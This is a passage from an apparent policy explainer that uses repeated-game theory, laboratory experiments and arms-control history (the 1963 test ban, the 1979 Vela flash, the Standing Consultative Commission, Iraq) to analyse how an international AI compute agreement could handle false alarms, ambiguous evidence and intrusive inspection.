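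The loss could be smaller still if punishment transferred value from the accused party to the other. Green and Porter's firms cannot do this because a low price does not reveal who overproduced, so the punishment hurts them all. An alarm at a particular data centre does indicate which party may have cheated. Suppose the accused party gives the other side something worth 1.2 in the next period, perhaps part of its allowance of chips. With a *q* of 5%, that is enough to deter cheating. Two honest parties would compensate each other equally often, so neither would lose on average. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved in 1994 that, if signals distinguish well enough between the parties' actions, very patient players can come close to full cooperation despite the noise.

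But such payments give each side a reason to accuse the other falsely. They would need an inspector who belongs to neither.

### How one error echoes

The two-state rule works smoothly because both sides see the same alarm and know when the race ends. Under tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for repeated games, each party instead copies what the other appeared to do in the last period. A single mistake can then lead the two sides to take turns punishing each other indefinitely.

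Suppose Washington and Beijing both comply, but American inspectors wrongly report a violation. In the next period, Washington races while Beijing complies. Beijing responds by racing in the following period, while Washington, having seen Beijing comply, returns to restraint. They keep swapping roles. If racing alone is worth 1.5 and being left behind is worth −0.5, each averages 0.5 per period, half of what mutual restraint would bring.

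If a second false alarm wrongly implicates the side that is complying at that moment, both sides race in the next period and then copy each other's racing forever. If each side falsely suspects a complying partner 5% of the time and always detects actual racing, this permanent racing begins after about 30 periods on average.

Forgiveness limits the damage from mistaken punishment. If each side randomly overlooks one in five apparent violations, an echo of retaliation dies out after a few rounds, and over the long run each side races about 17% of the time instead of always. But with a detection probability of 50%, secret cheating becomes worthwhile once the other side overlooks more than about 22% of apparent violations.

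Another remedy is leniency, which means waiting for more evidence before responding. For example, a party might race only after two alarms in a row. Suppose an alarm goes off 5% of the time when a partner is honest and 50% of the time when it cheats. Two alarms in a row then occur 0.25% of the time under honest conduct and 25% of the time under constant cheating, but only 2.5% of the time if the partner cheats in every other period. A lenient rule should therefore be based on the total number of alarms over a longer stretch, so that alternating does not help.

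### What people do when signals are noisy

Laboratory experiments show how players cope with these problems. Aoyagi and Fréchette had 240 students at Ohio State University play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. Mutual cooperation paid 25 points each, mutual defection paid 16 each, and a player who defected alone got 28 while the other got 15. After each round there was a 10% chance that the game would end. Players never saw each other's choices. They saw a number that varied randomly around an average of 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had.

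The next table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff from constant defection and 1 is the payoff from constant cooperation. The theoretical column shows the highest payoff players could get in a symmetric equilibrium.

| What players saw | Theoretical maximum | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact signal | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 5.7 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
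| Noise with a standard deviation of 14 | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal | 0 | 0.27 |
| Exact signal, but a randomly chosen partner every round | 0 | 0.42 |

More noise meant less cooperation, as the theory predicts, but players fell short of the theoretical maximum with little noise and exceeded it with a lot. The last row suggests why they exceeded it. These students cooperated fairly often even when the computer paired them anonymously and at random each round, so that they could not reward or punish a particular partner. Some of the cooperation under heavy noise therefore probably had little to do with monitoring, and a treaty designer should not count on the same goodwill from governments.

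As players gained experience during the session, cooperation rose where theory allowed it and fell where theory did not. In all but one of the noise conditions, the strategy that best fitted their choices was simply to cooperate if the latest signal was above some level and defect otherwise.

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied a different kind of error. Their 384 subjects at Harvard chose whether to cooperate, with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. The computer sometimes switched a choice to its opposite, and the partner saw the switched move and couldn't tell whether it was deliberate. This error resembles a developer miscounting and exceeding a training limit by accident.

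In the condition most favourable to cooperation, cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner 8.

| Chance that a move is switched | Overall cooperation | Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after it had broken down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

An error rate of 1 in 16 did not measurably reduce cooperation, because players became more patient with each other. At 1 in 8, patience was no longer enough to keep cooperation at the same level.

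Players could also expect to earn more by being slower to punish. Given what the other players were doing at the higher error rate, a player who punished only after two defections in a row could expect 29.7 points per game, compared with 29.0 for plain tit-for-tat, 24.0 for defecting forever after the first defection, and 21.0 for always defecting. Even so, about 23% of the subjects seem to have always defected. Someone who never tries cooperating doesn't find out that it earns more, and noise makes this harder to learn.

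When cooperating gave the partner only 3 points, always defecting was both the best and the most common choice. Forgiving a partner makes sense only if the agreement is worth much more to both sides than either could gain by cheating.

Punishing only after two defections in a row was not stable, because a player could exploit it by alternating between defection and cooperation. One lenient strategy was stable because of the errors. A player using it defects forever once two consecutive rounds have each included a defection. Without errors, an opponent could safely defect in the first round, since a single defection goes unpunished. Errors make this risky, because an accidental defection in the next round would start permanent conflict. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that, in the most favourable condition, this strategy is an equilibrium if the error rate is between about 3% and 28%.

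A 2016 project that repeated economics experiments reproduced this one's main findings, according to a catalogue of replications (FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*). *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared exact signals, noisy signals that both players saw, and noisy signals that only one player saw. Players sustained cooperation in all three settings, and they used more complex and more lenient strategies when signals were noisy.

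In all these experiments, a mistake lost players a few points and the next round began under the same conditions. Leniency is easier to learn in that setting than when an apparent mistake could be a rival's secret training run.

### Why more frequent reviews can hurt

Checking the evidence more often can make cooperation harder, even though parties that fear cheating will want to check as often as possible. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) proved this in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*. They compared three changes: a lower interest rate, which makes the future matter more; shorter periods between decisions; and faster reporting of the accumulated evidence. With perfect monitoring, all three have the same effect. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but the other two make it harder when the interest rate is already low.

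In the treaty example, where *q* is 20%, reviewing the evidence every period reduces the agreement's value by 35%. Suppose instead that inspectors hold back their readings and report them every second period, and that the parties race only if both readings were bad. Both readings are bad 4% of the time if both sides comply, and 10% of the time if one party cheats in one of the two periods.

The increase is small, so the race that follows must last 16 periods instead of 3. But races are now so rare that false alarms reduce the agreement's value by only 17%, half the previous loss. The same threat deters cheating in two periods, but honest parties bear the resulting loss only once.

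Pooling readings across periods works only under two conditions. The parties must not learn the first period's reading until the second period ends, because if it was clean, a party could cheat in the second period without risk. They must also value the future enough for the threat of a long race to deter them. With these numbers, pooling three periods would require a penalty larger than the whole value of the agreement.

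Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo tested a related idea in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*. Players acted as rival producers who saw only a noisy price, and the experiment varied how long players had to wait before changing their output. Quick reactions normally help cooperation because they cut short the gains from cheating, but that advantage disappeared when prices were noisy.

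For AI, the argument applies more to the timing of punishment than to the gathering of evidence. Inspectors could watch chips continuously but hold doubtful readings for six months and report them together. Holding back evidence gives a real cheater more time, so the delay must be much shorter than the response window.

### Conflicts that begin with a misread signal

Rivals without a formal agreement face the same noise and have no agreed rule for limiting its effects. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) compared three ways states could slow an arms race: acting alone, bargaining through their conduct, and negotiating. They considered four kinds of uncertainty that hinder these efforts: deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. Better sensors help mainly with imperfect intelligence. A government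 that can't control its own laboratories may break an agreement it meant to keep, and its partner will see a real violation.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014), in *Cycles of Conflict*, ask how a conflict that starts by mistake can end. Two groups take turns to act. Each wants peace if the other does, but thinks there is a small chance that the other is permanently hostile. Occasionally a peaceful act looks like an aggressive one. Whoever acts sees only a signal of the other side's last action, and so does not know how the conflict started.

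A group that sees aggression early on concludes that the other side is probably hostile and responds in kind. The other side sees that response and does the same. As time passes, there are more occasions on which a mistake could have started the conflict, so the group can infer less from aggression about whether the other side is hostile. Eventually it decides that a mistake is the more likely explanation and tries a peaceful act. If the other side is not hostile, peace returns until the next misreading.

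Let μ be the initial probability that the other side is hostile and π the chance that a peaceful act looks aggressive. A group that sees aggression in period *t* puts the probability of hostility at

μ/(μ + (1 − μ)(1 − (1 − π)^*t*)).

Suppose the other group has a 5% chance of being an aggressor, and each peaceful act has a 5% chance of being mistaken for aggression. If the other group appears to have attacked, the probability that it is an aggressor is 51% in the first period, then 35%, 27%, 22% and 19% in the next four. Suppose also that peace is worth 1, conflict 0 and a peaceful act towards an aggressor −3. A group will then risk a peaceful act once the probability is below about 21%, which happens in the fifth period. Any conflict therefore stops in period 5, 10, 15 and so on, whenever it began. Between two groups that both want peace, aggression occurs in about 10% of periods.

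Clearer signals help less than one would expect. If the rate of misreadings falls tenfold, to 0.5%, a single aggressive signal becomes much stronger evidence of hostility, and the groups take 36 periods to give each other another chance. Conflicts start less often but last longer, and aggression still occurs in about 8% of periods. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) makes the general point that conflict between parties who both want peace can remain likely even as misperception becomes very rare.

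The 2023 paper also separates misperception (seeing the other side's action wrongly) from misunderstanding (not knowing what the other side saw). Its example comes from US-China relations, the relationship that matters most for AI. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, most Americans thought the visit was consistent with existing policy, while China regarded it as a serious escalation. Each side then judged the other's reaction by its own reading of the visit.

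Misunderstanding is the easier of the two problems for a treaty to fix. In the 2014 model, conflicts spiral only because neither side knows how they began. A party that knew its peaceful act had been misread would try to correct the mistake. If both governments receive every alarm at the same time and keep a shared record of alarms and responses, each can tell retaliation from a new violation. Consultation procedures, which the next section covers, serve the same purpose.

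### Violations that a temporary race cannot answer

All of these remedies assume that the parties will still exist next period and be in much the same position. Temporary punishment threatens a party with the loss of some future cooperation, so it can only deter violations that gain the party less than that cooperation is worth.

With a *q* of 5% and the other numbers as before, the race must grow quickly as the gain from cheating rises.

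| Gain from cheating for one period (*h*) | Shortest race that deters cheating | Value lost to false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 periods | 8.5% |
| 1 | 3 periods | 12% |
| 2 | 7 periods | 22% |
| 4 | 36 periods | 44% |
| 4.5 | None | n/a |

Even ending the agreement for good cannot deter a gain of 4.5, which is less than five periods' worth of mutual restraint.

A breakout is worse than a large *h*, because a cheater that succeeds no longer needs the other side's cooperation. Suppose a successful breakout is worth 40, twice as much as permanent restraint, and inspectors stop half of all attempts. If an alarm leads to two periods of racing, an attempt is worth about 28 and compliance 18. If an alarm ends the agreement permanently, an attempt is worth about 20 and compliance 10. Cheating is worth more than compliance in both cases, so lengthening the race doesn't remove the incentive to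 cheat.

Raising the detection probability can deter this breakout, but it must be raised further if the agreement forgives, because a cheater that can soon return has little to lose by trying. With false alarms still at 5%, deterrence takes a detection probability of about 77% if the agreement ends after an alarm, and 95% if it resumes after two periods.

Racing may also leave permanent effects. A cartel can return to its old prices after a price war, but two countries that lift their limits on AI for six months will have more capable models at the end, and restoring the limits will not remove them. The race itself may be dangerous too. If each period of racing carried a 5% risk of a catastrophe that ended everything, one period would deter cheating as well as two periods without that risk. But with a false alarm in 5% of periods, two countries that both kept their word would run about a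 5% risk of causing such a catastrophe by mistake over 20 periods of restraint. For this reason, a suspension could be partial, for example by raising the training limit temporarily instead of removing it.

A fixed end date also weakens deterrence. In the last period of a three-year pause, the parties have no later cooperation to lose, so the threat of a temporary race deters nobody. Parties that foresee this have less reason to comply in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. The parties avoid this problem if they expect to renew the agreement.

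A treaty could therefore use two responses. Minor or doubtful violations, such as a training run slightly over the limit, would lead to a short, partial suspension. Only evidence of a large secret project would end the agreement. If false alarms about such projects came in 0.5% of periods instead of 5%, honest parties would lose about 9% of the agreement's value to the permanent penalty, and a detection probability of 56% would deter the breakout worth 40. The alarm would then have to be more than 100 times as likely when a party is cheating as when it is honest, and a single power reading or satellite image is unlikely to distinguish the two that well.

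## How ambiguous findings have been settled

Governments that police arms agreements have seldom had evidence strong enough to settle a suspected violation by itself. They have investigated further, let the matter drop, argued in public and, once, gone to war. Their choices depended as much on what they feared and wanted as on the quality of the evidence.

### Seven inspections or three

In the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted on-site inspections as a second check, to be used only in doubtful cases. In an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST, 2016), an American participant recalled that under this plan, a country could send a team to the spot to see what had happened if a "wiggle on the seismograph" looked suspicious.

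Moscow thought the inspections were a cover for spying. An *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian at the State Department records that in July 1962 the American ambassador reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was "obsessed" with the idea that Washington wanted to locate his missiles. The dispute narrowed to the number of inspections. According to a chronology in TIME, the Americans suggested 20 a year in 1960 and came down to seven by February 1963. The Soviets offered three, then none, then two or three. The Soviet negotiator Vasily Kuznetsov denied that the number had a scientific basis, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, also treats both sides' numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

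Seismology could still have narrowed the gap. Suppose inspectors chose at random among the year's unexplained tremors and always recognised a test site. Seven inspections would then be enough to deter a party with Gan's payoffs if there were no more than 22 such tremors, since even with 22 they would have a 32% chance of exposing one secret test. Three inspections would be enough only if there were no more than nine. (These figures and the unsourced ones below were calculated for this reference.) The two governments could have argued about how many tremors seismologists were unable to explain, and better instruments would have reduced the number of inspections needed.

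The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections for underground nuclear tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection. The treaty of 1963 therefore banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. An AI agreement could similarly limit large data centres but leave out the small clusters that inspectors find hardest to check.

### The flash of 1979

On 22 September 1979 the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash of light over the South Atlantic or the Indian Ocean. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere produce such a flash, and the satellite was built to detect them. But it was more than two years past its design lifetime, and its two light sensors recorded different strengths for the second pulse, an oddity described in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (Wright and De Geer, 2017).

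American experts disagreed about the cause. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) reports that a panel of scientists convened by the CIA found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom the CIA had consulted, said he would bet two to one on a test. The White House then appointed a panel under Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at MIT. The panel, which now included Garwin, concluded that the signal was probably not nuclear and more likely came from a small meteoroid hitting the satellite, and Garwin changed his mind.

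Other evidence did not settle the matter. Aircraft found no fallout, but the Air Force had taken several days to send them. A report of fallout in New Zealand rainwater was a false alarm. The Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sounds typical of a nuclear test at sea and traced them to South Africa's Prince Edward Islands. Some commentators thought no one would choose such rough seas for a test. O'Neill asked whether the rough seas might make the place more attractive to a country with something to hide.

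The United States never accused anyone of a nuclear test. A confirmed test would have pointed to Israel, South Africa or both, six months after President Carter brokered the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel. A senior defence intelligence official called the Ruina report a "whitewash". In Cohen and Burr's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, a report on a 2019 meeting of former officials, one panel member calls the idea of political pressure laughable. John Despres, who had worked on the case at the CIA, thought no pressure was needed, because the government required far more proof before acting than its intelligence could supply.

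Another participant in the meeting recalled Ruina saying that his job had been to see whether there was any explanation other than a nuclear explosion, though the panel member disputed that the others saw it that way. Some other explanation nearly always exists, so a panel that only looks for one will tend to conclude that there was no test. Bayes' rule compares how probable the signal is if there was a test with how probable it is if there was none. The CIA made a judgement of that kind when it put the chance of a test at more than 90%. The 2017 re-analysis by Wright and De Geer also found the flash consistent with a nuclear explosion, according to Space.com's *The Vela Incident*, but there is still no proof.

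### The Standing Consultative Commission

The 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limiting missile defences created the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both countries could raise doubts about compliance with their treaties. They met at least twice a year and kept their discussions confidential. In 1978 the State Department gave the Senate an account of the cases raised up to then.

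In 1973 American satellites spotted new silos at Soviet missile fields, which might have been forbidden launchers. Soviet officials said they were launch-control posts, and the Americans eventually agreed. The Americans also asked about an air-defence radar that seemed to be taking part in tests of missile defences. The Soviets denied any violation, but the activity stopped. In 1976 the Soviets acknowledged that they were late in dismantling old launchers, and agreed to hold back new submarines from sea trials until they caught up. The Soviets also complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked their satellites' view, and the United States later made the shelters smaller.

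In each case one side could explain itself or change a practice without giving up much, and it rarely had to admit a violation. Baker and colleagues quote Krass's view that such a commission must be "entirely on the side of preserving agreements". That worked as long as both governments wanted to preserve the agreements.

In the 1980s the Reagan administration made its complaints public. A 1987 White House report listed twelve Soviet violations or likely violations, and the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours arms control, replied to each. O'Neill compared the two documents and sorted the disputes by what the two sides disagreed about.

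| Subject of the dispute | Charges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 6 | Whether the Soviets had supplied the toxins in Cambodia's "yellow rain" |
| Treaty wording | 2 | Whether encrypting signals from missile tests "impedes" verification |
| Both | 2 | Whether the SS-25 missile could carry too much weight |
| Neither | 2 | A radar at Krasnoyarsk, which both American documents treated as a violation |

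The Soviets made similar charges in return, one of which was that the Americans had broken the commission's confidentiality.

Answers to some of the factual disputes came years later. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the treaty, six years after American intelligence had found it. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. In the case of yellow rain, the accusation weakened as many scientists came to think that the substance was mostly bee droppings. Answers this late would be useless in an AI agreement with a response window of a year or less.

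Better sensors would not have helped with the disputes about wording. An AI agreement that limits "training" would have to specify whether that includes adjusting a finished model or using one model to generate training data for another. Otherwise, the parties could disagree about whether a violation had occurred even if inspectors knew exactly what the chips had computed.

### Iraq

In 1979 the American government demanded so much proof that it never acted, but before invading Iraq it expected Iraq to prove that it had no banned weapons. The 1991 ceasefire required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction, and in September 2002 Saddam Hussein agreed to let inspectors return after an absence of almost four years. Their findings were ambiguous. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no such weapons and no consistent programme to make them.

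Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, explain the Iraq War with a model in which one state can secretly invest in weapons that would shift the balance of power. If its rival could see every such investment, the threat of preventive war would deter it and keep the peace. When investments can be hidden, a state may be tempted to make them, and its rival may attack without conclusive evidence. War becomes more likely as the information gets worse, and as the feared shift in power grows relative to the losses from fighting. David Lake, a political scientist who disagrees with them about Iraq, pointed out on the blog Duck of Minerva that weapons in their model take time to affect the balance, which gives the rival a window in which to attack. The response window in an AI agreement comes from the same kind of delay.

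A simple version of the reasoning compares the losses from a war with the expected losses from letting the programme succeed. If a successful programme would cause 20 times the losses of a war, attacking looks worthwhile once the chance that the programme exists passes 5%. Debs and Monteiro argue that after the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration saw a nuclear Iraq as a far greater danger than before and became willing to act on a small probability. It did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme, because a war there would have caused much greater losses and a North Korean bomb would have changed less.

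Lake attributes the Iraq War partly to cognitive bias, and says that Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes. Debs and Monteiro concede that their framework cannot explain why the administration feared an Iraqi bomb so much. The two accounts are compatible to that extent. A fearful government requires less evidence, and fear can also distort how it reads the evidence it has.

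Saddam added to the confusion by refusing to acknowledge that Iraq's nuclear programme was gone, possibly because he wanted Iran, Israel and his opponents at home to remain unsure whether it still existed. An AI laboratory might likewise exaggerate its progress to impress investors, and so make a country that is complying look guilty.

### A ladder of responses for AI

Baker and colleagues suggest five responses to an ambiguous finding, in order of severity.

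The inspector first asks for clarification. One recommendation is to do this through a permanent commission like the American-Soviet one. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the inspector opens a focused investigation of the site, activity or staff, for instance by checking a much larger random sample of the site's computations. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when it has a nuclear plant's whole stock of material measured again, which is slow and expensive. Investigations burden operators, which also gives them a reason to avoid careless errors.

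The next step is more intrusive inspection than the agreement normally allows. A routine check might tell the inspector only whether a data centre passed or failed, but a follow-up test could release more information, and eventually the inspector's staff could read the operator's code. In extreme cases the inspector could demand a precautionary pause, shutting down some or all of the suspect's data centres while the investigation continues. If the evidence remains unclear, the last response is a partial penalty, which the parties impose at reduced strength or only with some probability. This is meant to stop a party from building up a large violation out of many small ones, each too doubtful to punish in full.

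The first three responses work as second tests. Each clears most of the honest parties still under suspicion, which lowers the false-alarm probability *q*. Each also takes time and clears a few cheaters, which also lowers the detection probability *p*.

Suppose that within 12 months sensors raise alarms against 80% of cheaters and 10% of honest parties, and that alarms against cheaters arrive at a constant rate. Clarification takes a week and clears 60% of the honest parties and 10% of the cheaters. A focused investigation takes another month and clears 80% of the remaining honest parties and 10% of the remaining cheaters. Intrusive inspection takes two more months and clears 90% of the honest parties still under suspicion and 5% of the cheaters. The table counts a cheater as caught only if the last check ends before the response window closes. Gan calculates the shorter window for a project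 that starts two years into a pause.

| Checks before an accusation | Honest parties accused | Cheaters caught, 12-month window | Cheaters caught, 5.7-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 80% | 53% |
| Clarification | 4% | 71% | 47% |
| Clarification and focused investigation | 0.8% | 62% | 36% |
| All three | 0.08% | 53% | 22% |

With a 12-month window, the three checks cut false accusations by a factor of 125, and *p* stays well above the 32% needed to deter a party with Gan's payoffs. With the shorter window, the third check pushes *p* below that threshold. An agreement whose window shrinks over time therefore also has to shorten its investigations.

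A precautionary pause relieves the time pressure, because a suspect cannot get further ahead while its chips are off. If the pause begins after the focused investigation and lasts through the intrusive inspection, inspectors catch 35% of cheaters within the shorter window instead of 22%. Fewer than one in a hundred honest parties would have to shut down. Baker and colleagues point out that a pause gives assurance only about declared data centres. A secret project in a hidden building would continue, so the only remedy for that kind of suspicion is a faster investigation.

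The calculation also assumes that the checks make independent errors, which is unlikely if they rely on the same software. Some evidence has to be gathered quickly. The aircraft that searched for fallout in 1979 might have been more useful a few days earlier. A record of what a chip was computing may survive only if the agreement requires the operator to keep it.

### Fault or violation

When inspectors repeat a computation and get a different result, the cause may be cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the inspectors' own software. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, calls this the attribution problem. Cheaters have less to fear if they expect inspectors to accept malfunction as an excuse, but if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement.

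If sensors flag 80% of cheaters and the inspector accepts the excuse in 60% of those cases, a cheater has a 32% chance of being caught, which is right at Gan's threshold. If the inspector never accepts the excuse and two honest countries each have a 10% chance of a fault every year, the agreement has only a 12% chance of lasting ten years.

Inspectors can test some excuses for a mismatch by repeating the computation. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found between one and thirty random memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. At those rates, a site with 100,000 chips would have between one and 26 a year, so a single mismatch could well be innocent. A mismatch that persists needs another explanation, because the same random error would almost never recur when the computation is repeated. Software mistakes do recur, so a cheater could more plausibly blame a persistent mismatch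 on them.

Cankaya's design separates failures by how much doubt they leave. An operator fails outright if they cannot produce the data behind a recorded hash, or if the data do not match it. If the data match but the repeated computation gives a different result, or if the two countries' checking computers disagree, an investigation follows. An inspector could also cause faults deliberately, because each one can leak a little information about the operator's work. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults to allow, and to treat any beyond that number as suspicious.

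Suppose honest operation produces 12 unexplained faults a year on average, and the budget is 20. If the faults are independent, an honest operator exceeds the budget about 1% of the time. A cheater who needs to pass off 12 violations as faults exceeds it about 85% of the time, but one who needs only five stays within it about 84% of the time. A budget therefore works against cheating that has to be repeated often. Cheating that takes only a few violations requires a check that can distinguish each one from a fault.

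Cankaya also wants the parties to agree on steps of increasing disclosure that must end in a verdict of error or malice. He does not specify the steps, and asks readers with experience of nuclear, chemical and biological inspections for proposals. The commission's record suggests that some cases will never get such a verdict. For example, the Soviet radar stopped its suspicious activity and nobody established why it had started. An agreement could allow minor cases to remain unresolved in this way.

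### Who decides what an anomaly means

A procedure of this kind still depends on the officials who run it, because they have to decide whether an unexplained reading is a bookkeeping error or a sign of a secret project. Officials who want the agreement to last will be tempted to explain the reading away, and its opponents will be tempted to treat it as evidence of cheating. Daley gives an example of the second temptation from the test-ban debate. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favorable to it and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as reason enough to reject a ban.

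Even in an agreement that relies on incentives, the character of officials matters, because parties are deterred from cheating only if somebody acts on the alarms. Officials who explain away half of the justified alarms cut the detection probability in half, just as an accepted excuse does.

It is better to settle as much as possible before a dispute arises. Daley would have the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and how to respond, with responses ranging from extra inspections to a loss of market access. He also wants scientists from both sides to test the monitoring methods together, as the Group of Scientific Experts did over the two decades it spent developing the system later included in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing. To deal with far-fetched evasion scenarios, Daley proposes panels that both sides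 trust, with disclosed funding and independent replication. The panels would publish ranges of uncertainty but keep the details of evasion secret.

Daley expects these measures to limit the politics of verification but not remove it, which seems right. A government can still ignore a procedure it has signed, and O'Neill's doubts about whether an inspector will accuse as promised apply here too. But agreeing on the procedure in advance makes it easier to see when a government evades it. In 1979 the White House chose its panel's members and question after it knew which answer would be inconvenient. An AI agreement could name the panel and fix its question at the start, and require it to report by a set date how probable the evidence would be if the party were cheating and how probable if it were not.

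## What closer inspection costs the parties

Each step after an ambiguous finding takes inspectors further into a rival's buildings. The rival may refuse to let them in because it fears what they would learn while looking for cheating. Expense is seldom the reason. In Gan's model the expense of monitoring could end an agreement, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think inspection budgets are usually negligible compared with the costs of arming and war.

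### Transparent enough and still safe

Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states rarely agree to keep the same balance of power for less money, which would leave both better off. Armed forces took about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016. Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by giving the other side enough access.

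In their model, state B may secretly invest in arms. State A can respond with war or its own build-up, or it can offer B a better settlement in return for restraint. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring. If it stays closed, A has to rely on satellites and spies. If it opens up, A is more likely to notice an investment, but it also learns things that would help it in a war or an arms race.

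Let λ be the chance that B's investment succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded, and *k* the price of investing. Write *S* for the total value that an agreement saves the two sides (a different *S* from the payoff used so far), and *G* for how much better off B is when newly armed than when caught and punished. With a discount factor δ, an agreement can keep B honest if

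δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, since the agreement ends if the new weapons appear or if A detects the attempt. The right side is B's expected gain minus the cost of the attempt. Coe and Vaynman call the lowest τ that satisfies the condition the transparency requirement, and it serves the same purpose as the deterrence threshold.

The security requirement sets a highest acceptable τ. The more B reveals, the more A would gain by attacking or racing. Beyond some point A would rather use the information than keep the agreement, and it cannot credibly promise otherwise, so B refuses to reveal that much. If the lowest acceptable τ is above this limit, no agreement is possible.

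The model therefore predicts agreements without inspections where satellites and spies can see enough, and agreements with inspections where inspections reveal little besides compliance. In all other cases it predicts no agreement. If inspections revealed only compliance, an agreement would always be possible, however large the prize for cheating. B could open up until A was certain to notice any violation, and A would then be no worse off than without an agreement. It is doubtful that A would be no worse off in the case of AI, because a country that has paused may need months to restart, so a rival's breakout could leave it worse off than if it had never paused.

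The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman expect a modest rate of them to change little, but a higher rate to make agreements harder to sustain.

In this theory, refusing inspection is weak evidence of cheating. Coe and Vaynman show in their appendix that without an agreement, B stays closed to inspection even though A already knows B is arming. B's only reason is to avoid giving A an advantage in a conflict.

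### Iraq, warships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman's main case is Iraq, where American investigators later concluded that Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996. Full inspections could have shown this, but during the same years the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup.

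In Iraq, the sites that inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Saddam to open. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The Special Security Office both concealed weapons programmes and guarded Saddam, so interviewing its staff would have revealed how to reach him. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind, and recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing the danger. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

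This account, which draws on research by Gregory Koblentz, competes with the view that Saddam kept others guessing to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman say the evidence contradicts that view. They also reject Debs and Monteiro's claim that inspections could never have proved the absence of weapons, since the American-led Iraq Survey Group did so after the invasion at modest expense. But the Survey Group worked in a country whose government had fallen, so its success shows that complete access can settle the question but not whether any government would grant it.

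Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is hard to establish, because if Washington was ignoring evidence that the programmes had ended, as David Lake argued, it might have ignored better evidence too.

Their other cases compare successful agreements with failed ones. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them. The powers never agreed limits on armies or air forces, because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers and only inspectors could tell which they were making. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and so how little its guarantee to protect France was worth.

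In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time or place, then decided that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 missile treaty became possible after negotiators reduced what inspectors would see. Under the American plan, inspectors would watch one factory, using a sensor that detected whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones. Both governments knew that some violations would go undetected.

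These cases fit the theory well, but they do not show how often the trade-off prevents an agreement, because Coe and Vaynman chose them for their variety. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure measures how large the races were, not the share of spending that the trade-off caused.

Other scholars put politics first. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the espionage problem matters only once both sides are open to a deal, and that they currently are not. Responding to an older version of the political explanation, Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic opponents of arms control are powerful mainly because each side refuses the access that would satisfy them. Vaynman's 2026 book gives domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies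 in Agreement"*, it argues that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make agreements possible.

### What AI inspectors would come near

Inspectors at a data centre would come near three kinds of secret. One is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Unlike a missile inspector, who leaves with only a description of the weapon, an inspector who copied the weights would have the model itself.

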